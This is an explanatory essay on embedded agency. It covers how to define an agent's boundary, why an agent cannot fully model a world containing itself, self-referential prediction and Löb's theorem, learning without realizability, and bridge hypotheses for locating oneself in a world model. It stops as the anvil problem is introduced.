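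A frame can even include worlds where the agent never exists. Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor strikes before the person is born, so every row leads to the same world in that column. The person no longer controls whether they carry an umbrella, because no option guarantees it. They can still guarantee that they carry one if there is no meteor.

The drawback of this flexibility is that Garrabrant and colleagues assume from the start that an agent can choose freely from a set of acts. Nothing in a frame explains why a person has options and a rain cloud doesn't, and the weather can be "the agent" as easily as the person can. In a world with fixed rules, the theorist also has to decide which alternatives count as possible, as with the tumbling bacterium. To determine whether an artificial hand is part of its owner's body, someone would first have to decide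 whether the hand's movements are among the owner's options.

### Markov blankets

A third approach defines the body's edge statistically. It is common in work on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of brains and other self-maintaining systems. In active inference, a branch of this work, an agent acts to keep its inputs close to what its model of the world predicts. Specifying those inputs requires separating the agent from its environment, and the theory does this with a Markov blanket.

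Suppose a model has internal variables μ, external variables η and a set of variables *b* between them. Then *b* is a Markov blanket if

$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\; p(\eta \mid b)$$

Someone who knows the state of a Markov blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. Suppose a room is equally likely to be hot or cold, a laptop's case matches the room nine times out of ten, and the chip inside matches the case nine times out of ten. If we learn only that the room is hot, the probability that the chip is hot is 82%. If we learn that the case is hot, the probability is 90%, and it stays at 90% whatever we then learn about the room. The temperature of the case is therefore a Markov blanket between the chip and the room.

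In the free energy literature, an agent's Markov blanket consists of sensory states, which the outside affects, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Lewandowski and colleagues note that their own boundaries are similar to Markov blankets. However, their boundary-space determines exactly what a region does next, while a Markov blanket describes which variables carry information about which others.

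A common objection to this idea is that a statistical boundary in a model need not be a physical boundary in the world. *Hybrid Life* (2022), a review of research on combinations of living and artificial systems, cites two papers that criticize the idea: *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg and colleagues, and a technical critique of the free energy principle by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai.

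It is easy to find Markov blankets that are not the boundaries of bodies. Suppose a model contains only three variables: whether it rained, whether the pavement is wet, and whether a pedestrian slipped. If rain makes people slip only by wetting the pavement, then the wetness of the pavement is a Markov blanket between the rain and the slip, but the pavement does not enclose a body. The blanket also disappears if the modeller adds that rain can cause a slip by getting into the pedestrian's eyes, although nothing about the street has changed.

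A physical barrier can also exist without a Markov blanket. Suppose the chip inside the case warms up slowly. Its present temperature then depends on how hot the case was an hour ago. The room's present temperature is evidence about that earlier temperature, so it helps us estimate the chip's temperature even if we know how hot the case is now.

Defenders have two replies. One is that a blanket is only a tool for building models, so using one implies nothing about where a physical edge is. This answers the objection but gives up on using blankets to find out where a body ends. The more ambitious reply is that only models whose variables follow the real physical dynamics count. A cell's membrane limits what can reach the inside, and an accurate model should reflect that. This seems right for membranes, but a modeller would then need to know the physical facts about the membrane first, and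 the blanket would be a summary of them.

### An observer's distinction

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela accepted that somebody has to draw the boundary between a body and its surroundings. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, explains their view with a sealed pressure vessel full of gas. In their view, the vessel does not exist as a separate thing until a community of observers uses language to distinguish it from its background. They can describe it as a single object with a volume and a temperature, or as a large collection of molecules.

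This avoids the trouble with the other three approaches, which all needed someone to choose a region, a frame or a set of variables. Its main weakness is that it seems to make all boundaries equally good. It also looks circular, since observers have bodies too. Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, says that bringing in the observer takes out "an enormous explanatory loan". Maturana and Varela try to account for the observer by explaining living systems first, then cognition as something living systems do, and finally the language observers use to make distinctions.

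Even without that theory, the observer's freedom has limits. An observer can decide whether to count the charger as part of the laptop, but that choice doesn't change how long the laptop runs once unplugged. Some boundaries make such facts much easier to state than others.

### A body that moves

A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid in the Game of Life. After twelve steps, it has completely left the three-by-three square where it started, so its body can't be a fixed set of locations.

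In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), Beer began to analyse the glider as a model of a living thing. "Autopoiesis" (literally "self-production") is Maturana and Varela's term for a network of processes that produces the components it needs to keep going. Their standard example is a living cell.

Beer first defines a glider as its "on" cells plus the neighbouring "off" cells, which form its boundary. People usually mean only the "on" cells when they talk about a glider, but Beer includes the "off" cells because the "on" cells will change in the right way only if the cells next to them are off. Defined this way, a glider has 16 configurations. It can have either of two shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket, and each shape can face four ways and has a mirror image.

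Beer uses Maturana and Varela's distinction between organization and structure to say when a glider is still the same glider. A thing's organization is the set of relations that make it the kind of thing it is. For a pressure vessel, the wall has to stay whole and hold the gas. The structure is everything about the particular vessel, down to the position and speed of each molecule. The structure changes constantly, for example when someone heats the vessel or pumps in more gas, but it remains a pressure vessel as long as the wall holds. If the vessel melts, it loses its organization and no longer exists as a pressure vessel.

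Beer tested the glider in every possible immediate surrounding. The 24 cells around it can be on or off in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 ways. He put the wedge and the rocket in each of these surroundings and checked whether a glider was still there after one step. The wedge survived in 72,440 cases (0.43%) and the rocket in 22,496 (0.13%). In some of these cases the glider kept its course, and in others it turned or reversed direction. By Beer's criterion it is the same glider in all of them, because its organization never failed.

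When Beer let the wedge's surroundings develop by themselves on an otherwise empty grid, the glider lasted at least two steps in only 4,458 of the 72,440 surviving cases, and more than ten steps in 2,241.

The glider also shows how to describe a body that moves. A theorist can use a rule that first finds the glider and then reads its configuration, instead of always reading the same cells. Beer considers three ways to count the glider's states. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells whose edges wrap around, a glider has 160,000 states if we include its position, since there are 16 for each cell. It has 16 if we include only its shape, direction and mirror image. It has two, wedge and rocket, if we ignore differences that don't matter from the glider's own point of view.

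In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) tried to work out the glider's viability region from its organization alone. They listed the small processes that turn cells on, turn them off or keep them as they are, and recorded which processes depend on the products of which others. This gave a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes depend on others, but nothing in the network depends on them. They involve cells that the glider sheds as it moves, so Beer and colleagues treat them as waste and leave them out of the closed network. This gives a fairly clear rule for where a body ends. A process belongs to the body if it both depends on the rest of the body and helps to sustain it.

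From this network they recovered the 16 configurations and then the viability region. They considered blocks of 78 cells, each big enough for a glider and the two rings of cells around it. They needed the second ring because it helps determine what happens in the first, which the glider moves onto. About one in two million of the possible patterns in a block has a glider at its centre. Of those, only about one in 800 still has a glider after the next step.

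However, we cannot tell from the viability region alone whether a glider is still the *same* one. A glider can break up and its debris can later form another, in which case the world leaves the viability region and then returns to it. Beer's 2014 paper treats destruction as permanent, so the second glider is a new individual even if it looks exactly like the first. Game of Life enthusiasts have techniques for turning a glider around. In every case Beer examined, the technique destroys the glider and builds a new one a few steps later, though we cannot see this from the states before and after the turn.

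Beer and colleagues' method removes much of the observer's choice, but treating any interruption as the end is still partly the theorist's decision. They say that a glider has disintegrated if anything disrupts its organization to any degree. They admit that they could have counted it as a survivor if it re-formed immediately, which would have changed the viability region.

### Patterns spread over time

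Beer starts with a glider at one moment and asks whether it lasts until the next. Biehl and Polani instead treat an entity as a whole pattern spread over space and time, so its state at one moment is only part of it. States at different moments belong to the same entity if they are parts of the same pattern. It is then difficult to say which patterns are entities, since any set of cells at any set of times forms a pattern.

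Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, uses a test that he calls complete local integration. Take a pattern *x* and a way π of splitting it into parts, and compare the probability of the whole pattern with what it would be if the parts were independent:

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)}$$

If the number is positive, the parts make each other more likely. A pattern is an entity if the number is positive for every way of splitting it into parts.

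A row of cells shows how the test can identify something that moves. Each cell starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. At every step, each cell copies its left-hand neighbour's previous value, except that one time in ten it takes the opposite value. The pattern "cell 1 is 1 now, and cell 2 is 1 at the next step" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If its two parts were independent, the probability would be 0.25, so the pattern scores about 0.85 bits. The pattern "cell 1 is 1 now, and cell 1 is 1 at the next step" has a probability of 0.25 and scores zero, so the test accepts a 1 that moves along the row but rejects one that only seems to stay in place.

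It also separates expected changes from unexpected ones. If the travelling 1 turns into a 0, the two-step pattern scores about −2.3 bits, and the entity ends there. A pattern can move, and in other worlds change shape, and remain one entity as long as its earlier stages made the later ones more likely.

However, a travelling 0 scores as well as a travelling 1 in this world, so what looks like empty space can count as an entity. A run of two steps passes the test, and so does a ten-step run that contains it, so the test doesn't determine when an entity begins or ends. It also requires a probability for every pattern, which a theorist can calculate for a row of cells but not for a laptop.

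### Replacing the parts one by one

Suppose the laptop's owner replaces the battery, then the screen, the drive and the motherboard, until no original parts are left. This is a version of the puzzle about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one at a time.

Defining the body as a fixed set of locations gives strange answers. The laptop keeps the same body if it stays on the desk during all the repairs, but gets a different one if its owner carries it into the kitchen with every part intact.

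Maturana and Varela's distinction works better. The parts belong to the structure, so replacing them is harmless if the relations that make the machine a laptop still hold. They do when the owner changes the battery while the charger keeps the laptop running. Changing the motherboard is harder to classify, because the laptop cannot run without one. Under the strict rule that Beer and colleagues use for gliders, the old laptop ends when the technician takes out the board, and a new one begins when the next board goes in. They also mention a more lenient rule, under which it is the same laptop throughout.

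This is difficult to apply to machines for two reasons. First, a living cell makes its own parts, but the laptop depends on a technician, so the processes that maintain the laptop do not form a closed network unless we include the technician and the factory. Second, somebody has to decide which relations are essential. A person who cares about running programs might say that the laptop ceased to exist when the technician replaced the motherboard, while someone who thinks of it as a case with a keyboard might not notice the change.

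Biehl's test depends on whether the earlier stages make the later ones more likely. Suppose the owner replaces the drive ten times, and each new drive copies a bit from the last with 90% reliability, far worse than any real drive. The first and last drives then agree about that bit only 55% of the time, little better than chance. Yet if the bit stays the same through all ten replacements, the whole series passes the test as easily as a single copy does, with a weakest split of 0.85 bits. The first and last stages can be almost independent and still belong to one entity, because each stage depends strongly on the one before it. If the owner installs blank drives instead, the bit carries no information forward, and any continuity has to come from the other parts.

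The approaches differ most if the technician keeps all the old parts and later builds a second laptop from them. Both machines then have the organization of a laptop, so we can't use organization alone to determine which one the owner bought. Beer's rule about interruptions counts against the rebuilt machine, because its parts spent months in a drawer without being a laptop. Both machines could pass Biehl's test, since the scratches on the old case and the files on the new drive are each evidence of the same past.

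## Can an agent hold a complete model of a world that contains it?

Once a theorist has decided which part of the world is the agent's body, the number of states that body can be in limits what the agent can believe. Different beliefs require different body states, as different memories do, so an agent running on a laptop with 404 possible states can have at most 404 different beliefs about how the whole world is, however it is programmed.

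### Counting beliefs and world states

Let *X* be the set of body states and *Y* the set of states of everything else. If every combination can occur, there are |*X*| × |*Y*| world states. An agent that could match each of them with a correct belief would need

$$|X| \ge |X| \times |Y|$$

For a finite body, this is true only if *Y* has one member, which means that nothing outside the body ever varies.

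In the three-cell world, where the body is cells 1 and 2, an agent in body state 10 believes the same thing whether the world is in state 100 or 101. The agent has only four beliefs for eight world states, so it can be exactly right in at most four of those states.

The agent can be exactly right in 1/|*Y*| of world states, however much memory its body has. With a third cell in its body and one cell still outside, for example, it has eight possible beliefs about 16 world states.

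The main reply to this argument is that some combinations may never occur. If cell 3 always equals cell 1, only four world states are possible: 000, 010, 101 and 111. Each body state occurs in exactly one of them, so an agent that assumes this regularity can be right about the whole world, including itself.

Whether a complete model is possible also depends on which world states can occur, not just how many, because the body's state must fix the state of everything else. If the four possible world states were 000, 001, 110 and 111, an agent in body state 00 could not tell whether cell 3 was 0 or 1.

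Every measurement relies on a small regularity of this kind, such as the one between a thermometer's reading and the room's temperature. But a body that uses cell 1 to track cell 3 can't use cell 1 to record anything else, and a laptop has far too few states to track every object in the room this way. The agent also has to be right about the regularity. If cell 3 stopped following cell 1, nothing inside the body would reveal it.

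### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a similar result in the philosophy of physics. He showed that observers cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or by chance.

The theorem assumes that observers know about the whole system only through the state of their own part of it. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010), which restates the theorem, uses the term "inference map" for the step from the observer's state to a conclusion about the whole. It also assumes that observers can distinguish between any two different states of their own. This is a generous assumption, since a laptop, for example, doesn't detect every change in its memory.

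The theorem also requires two different states of the whole system in which the observer's state is the same, such as the world states 100 and 101. The observer can't tell which of the two is actual. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), such a pair exists in every non-trivial case. In classical physics, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole system.

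Breuer's theorem still holds if the body has infinitely many states, but the counting argument can fail. For example, a body might store a whole number of any size, with a single bit outside it. There are as many whole numbers as pairs of a whole number and a bit, so counting no longer rules out a complete model. Yet if the body stores 5, the agent still can't tell whether the outside bit is 0 or 1.

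The word "present" also matters in the infinite case, because an agent can have a complete record of the world as it was one step ago. Suppose the body replaces its number *n* with 2*n* plus the outside bit. If *n* was 5 and the bit was 1, the body now stores 11, and anyone who knows the rule can work back to 5 and 1. The agent still doesn't know the present state, because the bit may have changed since. A finite body can't keep such a record, because it has fewer states than the world had.

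Neither argument applies if the outside bit always matches whether the stored number is odd or even, because then no two possible world states look the same from inside.

### Monitoring oneself

An engineer might try to get around these limits by adding a component that monitors all the others. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, argue that this can never give a complete self-representation, because the monitor is also part of the system. They compare the number of bits that a component reads with the number it takes to build the component. For a simple kind of decision tree that reads *m* bits, the number needed to build it grows in proportion to

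$$m^2 \log_2 m$$

This expression equals 192 with eight inputs, so a component that reads eight bits could not read all of its own parts. A second monitor would have the same problem.

The component could read its parts a few at a time, but Fields and colleagues also rely on a theorem by the mathematician Edward Moore, which states that no finite series of tests can establish what an unknown machine does in general. A lamp that lights the first thousand times someone presses its switch may be built to stay dark on the next press. An agent that experiments on itself likewise cannot establish what it does in general.

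Fields and colleagues conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", which is stronger than what they prove. An incomplete model can be accurate about what it covers. A laptop's forecast that its battery will last four hours and 33 minutes leaves out nearly everything about the laptop, but the laptop can still check the forecast against its clock.

Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, found a limit that doesn't depend on size. In his model, an observer answers yes or no to a question about some system, and the answer then becomes part of the observer's own state. An observation is perfect if the observer is in a condition that lets it answer correctly whatever state the system is in. Aerts also assumes that a perfect observer can reverse its answers, since anyone who can test for a property can test for its absence.

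He then supposes that an observer could judge perfectly whether its own observations are perfect. Because the observer can reverse its answers, it must in some state answer "no, this observation is not perfect". If that answer is correct, the observation was perfect, and the answer should have been yes. The contradiction resembles the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true".

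Aerts points out that his result agrees with Breuer's, but the two limits have different causes. Breuer's theorem wouldn't apply to an observer that was the entire world, because nothing outside it could vary, but that observer still couldn't certify its own accuracy. Aerts allows that real observers can be right about many things with high probability. Someone else can also check them, but that person's accuracy then needs checking too. His conclusion that no observer can know its own state perfectly depends on treating the observer's accuracy as part of that state. Without that step, he has shown only that an observer can't be the final judge of its own reliability.

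### Knowing the rules and knowing the state

Demski and Garrabrant sum up the size problem as "an agent can't fit inside its own head". One objection is that a whole can have a shorter description than one of its parts. The words "every string of 64 zeros and ones, in order" describe a list with about 18 billion billion entries, but a typical entry takes all 64 digits to specify. An agent physically smaller than its world might therefore still have room for an exact description of it.

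A program can even contain a description of itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The trick also works in English:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. The phrase is used once as an order and once as text to copy, so the copy doesn't need another copy inside it, and another inside that.

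An agent can store the rules of a world larger than itself if those rules are short. The rule for the Game of Life is short: a black cell stays black if two or three of its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if exactly three are. An agent built out of cells in that world could store the rule, even though the grid is infinite. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, but they say it might still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

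The counting argument concerns the current state, which a quine doesn't contain. While a quine runs, the computer also tracks which instruction comes next and how much text it has printed, and these change while the source code stays the same.

A memory can hold a description of its full current state, but this reduces how much information it can store. Suppose an eight-bit memory always stores the same four bits in both halves. Anyone who knows this can read the state of the entire memory from either half. However, the memory now uses only 16 of its 256 possible states, so it stores four bits of information instead of eight. It still has no information about anything outside it. As with the cell that always matched its neighbour, the regularity that makes the model possible also leaves fewer states available.

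Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee knowing what will happen, either. Fields and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can always work out what a program will do from its source code. An agent with access to its own source code could still be unable to predict its own behaviour.

Speed is also a problem, because one update of the automaton that Lewandowski and colleagues describe can take several steps of world time. If the agent takes ten steps of world time to simulate one step of the world, after 100 steps it has simulated only ten. It can predict events before they happen only by finding a shortcut, such as ignoring most of the details.

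### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast is an event in the world, and it can affect what it forecasts. This is sometimes harmless, as when the laptop's forecast includes the extra watt used to compute it.

In other cases, no correct forecast exists. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who wants to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and intend to build the road wherever the map doesn't show it. No amount of memory or knowledge would help the mapmaker, because any map they drew would be wrong.

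A laptop cannot correctly forecast whether its battery will be flat by midnight if its owner plugs it in whenever it forecasts a flat battery and otherwise lets it run down. Whichever outcome it forecasts, the owner's response produces the other one. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) derives general limits on prediction and control from the fact that the devices involved are part of the same universe as the things they predict and control.

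Probabilities can sometimes remove the contradiction. Suppose the laptop gives a probability *p* that the battery will be flat, and the owner plugs it in with that same probability. The battery is then flat with probability 1 − *p*, and the forecast is correct if

$$p = 1 - p$$

which gives *p* = 1/2. But if the owner plugs the laptop in whenever *p* is above one half, and never otherwise, no value of *p* works. For any *p* up to one half the battery is certain to be flat, and for any higher *p* it is certain not to be.

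Game theorists use randomness in a similar way. Two rock-paper-scissors players can't both predict each other's moves and play to beat them, because they can't both win. The contradiction disappears if each player picks every move with probability 1/3, because neither can then gain by knowing the other's strategy. But this solution gives the players each other's strategies. If two programs try to work them out by running copies of each other, neither ever finishes.

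Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a more general solution in 2015, the *reflective oracle*. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Normally, an oracle can't answer questions about machines that use it, so those questions require a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on endlessly. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that use it, and it avoids contradictions by answering at random when a definite answer would produce one.

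For example, a machine asks the oracle, "Will I output 1 with a probability above one half?", and then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and yes would be wrong. If it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, and no would be wrong. If it answers yes half of the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the rules for reflective oracles permit either answer.

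With such an oracle, agents can reason about one another and themselves as they would about any other part of the world. According to Demski and Garrabrant, this gives agents that learn about each other a very general way to assign some probability to each other's true behaviour. The main limitation is that the agents must have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Reflective oracles therefore show that an agent can, without contradiction, hold accurate beliefs about a world that contains it, but they don't show how an agent with limited processing power could form those beliefs.

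### When self-knowledge gets in the way of choosing

An agent that is certain it will take the ten-dollar bill gets 0/0 when it calculates the probability of any outcome given that it takes the five. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that it will take the five, the probability of getting five dollars given that it does so is 0.01/0.01, or 1. However, the reason for the doubt matters. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it can imagine doing so only if it has gone insane. If that is why it keeps going left, its reasoning is wrong even though the formula gives an answer.

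A better way to create doubt is to have the agent occasionally try each option, at moments it can't predict. It can then learn from experience what each one leads to. But a rare, unpredictable act can have different results from a habit. For example, an applicant for a security guard job might get away with a single impulsive theft, but an employer who is a good judge of character would never hire one who steals as a matter of policy.

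The agent that searches for proofs takes the ten by default, and takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five pays more. It ends up taking the five, but division by zero isn't the cause of this mistake. The agent's program and the program for its world can refer to each other's source code by the same trick that a quine uses. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing".

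Suppose there were a proof of *P*. The agent would find it and take the five, and it would get five dollars, so the first half of *P* would be true. The second half would be true as well, since its condition would be false. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, then applies:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

The box means "it is provable that". If it is provable that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then *P* is provable. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself if it has enough time, so a proof of *P* exists, and the agent takes the five.

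People don't have this problem when someone offers them the two bills, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect advanced machines to have it either. They use the example because it shows that nobody has a satisfactory theory of what it means for an agent to consider an action it knows it won't take.

### Learning without the true world on the list

Demski and Garrabrant say that an embedded agent will usually have to learn without realizability, the assumption that the true world is among its hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads three-quarters of the time or one-quarter of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the heads-heavy hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three.

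After five more heads than tails, the agent thinks the odds are 243 to 1 that the coin favours heads, and after five more tails than heads, it is just as confident that the coin favours tails. With a fair coin, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent alternates forever between being nearly certain of one false conclusion and nearly certain of the other. More evidence doesn't correct this, even though the agent applies the rules of probability perfectly.

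Demski and Garrabrant list several other things that can go wrong. The agent's probabilities may not match how often events happen, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be badly off, and it may fail to identify what causes what.

The agent does keep one guarantee. Let its loss on each toss be $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the actual result. If a hypothesis *h* started with probability π(*h*), the agent's total loss exceeds that of *h* by at most

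$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

If the agent starts with equal confidence in its two hypotheses, this is one bit, however many times it tosses the coin. But the guarantee compares the agent only with hypotheses on its list. Over a thousand tosses, its loss will typically be almost 200 bits greater than that of someone who knows the coin is fair.

AIXI has the same kind of guarantee. Its predictions are never much worse than those of any computable method, even if the world is not computable. But all the known results about how well its actions turn out assume realizability. Demski and Garrabrant worry less that the world might be uncomputable than that AIXI defines rationality only for agents much bigger than the world they live in.

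The true laws of physics may be short enough for an embedded agent to include in its list of hypotheses, as realizability requires, but the agent may be unable to test them. To learn by Bayes' rule, it needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes its observations, and it may be unable to compute this for a world that contains it. If it can't work out what the true laws predict, it can't raise their probability when the prediction comes true.

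Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Treating it like uncertainty about a coin doesn't work, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent that updates on each theorem it proves has no correct hypothesis to settle on, so its beliefs can swing back and forth. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction as a partial remedy. It relaxes the requirement that nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against the agent, applying it only to bets that someone can work out quickly.

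### Learning in a big world

An agent that can't represent the whole truth about its world may do better to keep revising a rough model than to look for a final one. Javed and Sutton called the idea behind this the big world hypothesis in 2024. An agent too small to store the best fixed solution should keep adjusting to the part of the world it is currently dealing with. Similarly, a driver with room for only one street map could still cross a continent by replacing the map in each town.

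Researchers have usually studied this question by artificially limiting an agent's resources, such as memory, computing time or energy. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, the agent is limited by its place in the world, because it is an automaton that occupies a finite group of cells. With a constant input, an automaton with four internal states must return to an earlier state within four steps and then repeat itself. It therefore can't flash a light on every fifth step, but its surroundings have no such limit.

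Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure called interactivity for how well an agent keeps adapting. It uses algorithmic complexity *K*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. An agent's behaviour here includes both its inputs and its outputs, and its interactivity is

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future given the past as input. Interactivity is high when behaviour is complicated but predictable from the past. If the agent will output a thousand zeros, both terms are small and interactivity is close to zero. If it will output a thousand coin tosses, both terms are about a thousand bits, since the past doesn't help, and interactivity is again close to zero. But if it will repeat a thousand random bits that it produced earlier, the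 first term is about a thousand bits and the second is small, so interactivity is high.

The agent's capacity sets an upper bound on this number. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with capacity, by describing an agent that uses part of its memory to store its history and the rest to search through possible futures. A larger agent can therefore achieve more, and extra capacity remains useful to an agent of any finite size.

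No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. They compare two copies of a predictor, one frozen and one that keeps learning as the agent acts. Interactivity is the sum of the frozen copy's squared errors minus the sum of the learning copy's. If the frozen copy makes errors of 1, 2 and 3 while the learning copy makes errors of 1, 1 and 1, interactivity is 14 − 3 = 11.

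In the task, the agent has no surroundings and observes only its own actions. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, which a policy network computes from the previous action. A linear predictor, a grid of a million adjustable weights, forecasts future actions. At every step, the policy plans ten actions ahead and adjusts itself to increase interactivity. To do this, it has to keep producing actions that the predictor can't yet forecast but can quickly learn to.

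The researchers compared two kinds of policy network with up to four layers. A deep linear network only multiplies and adds, so it can represent only what a single layer could, however many layers it has. The other kind also sets negative values to zero between layers (ReLU), which lets it represent far more functions.

The deep linear policy, the simpler of the two networks, sustained its interactivity, while the ReLU policy's collapsed. The linear policy's actions formed a wave that slowly changed shape, so a fixed linear predictor could follow it for a while but not indefinitely. The ReLU policy's actions had no predictable pattern. Widening the linear network raised its interactivity slightly, while deepening it raised interactivity a lot and made it fluctuate more. The paper shows these results as curves with error bands and reports no statistical test.

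Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This follows partly from the definition of interactivity, because a predictor that stops learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy, so its interactivity is zero. The proof does not establish whether high interactivity would help an agent with a different goal, such as keeping its battery charged. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that high interactivity would indicate an ability to learn other behaviour, but they describe this as speculation.

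The ReLU networks may also have failed for more ordinary reasons than an inability to adapt. Planning ten steps ahead through four layers means training through the equivalent of 40 layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability could explain part of the difference. The predictor was also linear in every run, which may have favoured a policy whose actions a linear predictor could learn.

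## How does an agent find its own body in its world model?

A world model can describe every object in a warehouse without marking any of them as the agent. Similarly, the equations of physics describe where each particle is and how it moves, but no term in them means "here" or "mine". The agent starts with a stream of inputs and a memory of past ones. To test the model against that stream, the agent needs a rule that identifies which physical events in the model are its own inputs.

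An agent whose hypotheses describe whole worlds has to find itself in them before it can predict its observations. This is the central difficulty in naturalized induction, the problem of learning a world model that includes the learner. AIXI avoids it because its hypotheses are programs that output the agent's observations directly.

### Two identical robots

Suppose a warehouse has two identical robots, each with one camera and the same program. Camera 1 faces a lamp that is on in 80% of minutes, at random, and camera 2 faces one that is on in 20%. One of the robots has a world model that is right about all of this, but the robot still doesn't know whether the images it receives come from camera 1 or camera 2.

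The agent can find out by updating on the images it receives. Each bright image multiplies the odds in favour of camera 1 by 0.8/0.2, or four, and each dark image divides them by four. If the agent starts with equal confidence in the two answers, then after three bright images and one dark one the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

When a warehouse robot learns which robot it is, it learns nothing new about the warehouse, because "I am robot 1" and "I am robot 2" are consistent with the same world state. So even a complete description of the world would not be enough for it to work out which robot it is. But the answer affects what it should do. When robot 1's battery is nearly flat, the robot should go and charge if it is robot 1 and carry on working if it is robot 2. Philosophers call beliefs such as "I am robot 1" self-locating.

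If both lamps were on half of the time, the robot could learn nothing about the camera from the images unless it also had a log of when each lamp was on. With a log, one minute in which the lamps differed would be enough. If the two robots' inputs always matched, no amount of input would be enough. Waving an arm to see which robot moved would not help, because the other robot runs the same program on the same inputs and would wave at the same time. The robots would need something that turns out differently for each of them, such as a coin toss.

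With the robots, it is also unclear whether a copy's moves belong to the agent or to its environment. Demski and Garrabrant say the answer depends on where the agent draws the boundary around itself.

### Bridge hypotheses

The rule that the warehouse robot was looking for is a bridge hypothesis, a claim about which physical events in a modelled world correspond to the agent's own experiences or inputs. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, argued that an embedded agent needs such hypotheses alongside its physical ones, and that it has to learn them. If *w* is a physical hypothesis and *b* is a bridge hypothesis, the agent can update on pairs of them:

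$$P(w, b \mid \text{inputs}) \propto P(w)\; P(b \mid w)\; P(\text{inputs} \mid w, b)$$

The agent supplies its inputs, a list of possible worlds, a list of possible bridges for each world, and starting probabilities for all of them. It gets back a probability for every combination of world and bridge. In the warehouse, the world *w* was already certain and the bridge *b* had two possible values.

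Bensinger compares this with a dualistic agent called Alice, who trades single bits with an environment called Everett. Alice considers four hypotheses: Everett always sends 0, always sends 1, repeats her last bit, or reverses it. If she sends 1 and gets 1 back, only the second and third survive, each with probability one half. Alice also has a bridge rule, but it is trivial and she can't question it. Under this rule, each bit Everett sends appears unchanged in her input. None of her hypotheses allows Everett to edit her memory, change her program or switch her off.

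The reason to learn the rule is that real connections between matter and experience are complicated and can change. Suppose a technician swaps the wires for red and blue in the robot's camera. A robot with a fixed bridge has to conclude that every red thing in the warehouse turned blue and every blue thing turned red, whereas a robot that learns its bridge can consider whether something happened to its camera, which would explain all the changes at once. Bensinger's own example is an agent that modifies itself and then experiences its surroundings as smells instead of colours.

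A program can also go wrong by separating its categories too little. TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976, represented falling only as one character moving another. When Henry Ant slipped into a river, the program inferred that gravity had pulled him in and must therefore be in the river too. Henry was rescued by his friend Bill Bird, but gravity had no friends to rescue it, so the program wrote "Gravity drowned." Bensinger wants an agent that keeps its data and hypotheses separate, as Alice does, but has flexible rules for connecting them.

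A flexible enough bridge can make a world model fit any input perfectly while predicting nothing. For example, the "world" could be just a list of all 256 possible eight-bit images, with a bridge that picks out whichever image the robot is receiving. Penalizing long rules helps, because picking one image out of 256 takes eight bits, as many as storing the image itself. Picking one robot out of two takes only one bit, and picking one out of a thousand takes about ten.

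But that calculation assumes someone has already listed the robots. If the description covers only particles, the rule has to specify which trillions of them make up a camera and how their motions become an image. Its length also depends on the language we write it in. Bensinger says that even formalizing how bridge hypotheses should work is an open problem.

### The anvil problem

An agent that doesn't represent its hardware has no reason to protect it. Writers on embedded agency usually illustrate this with an anvil.

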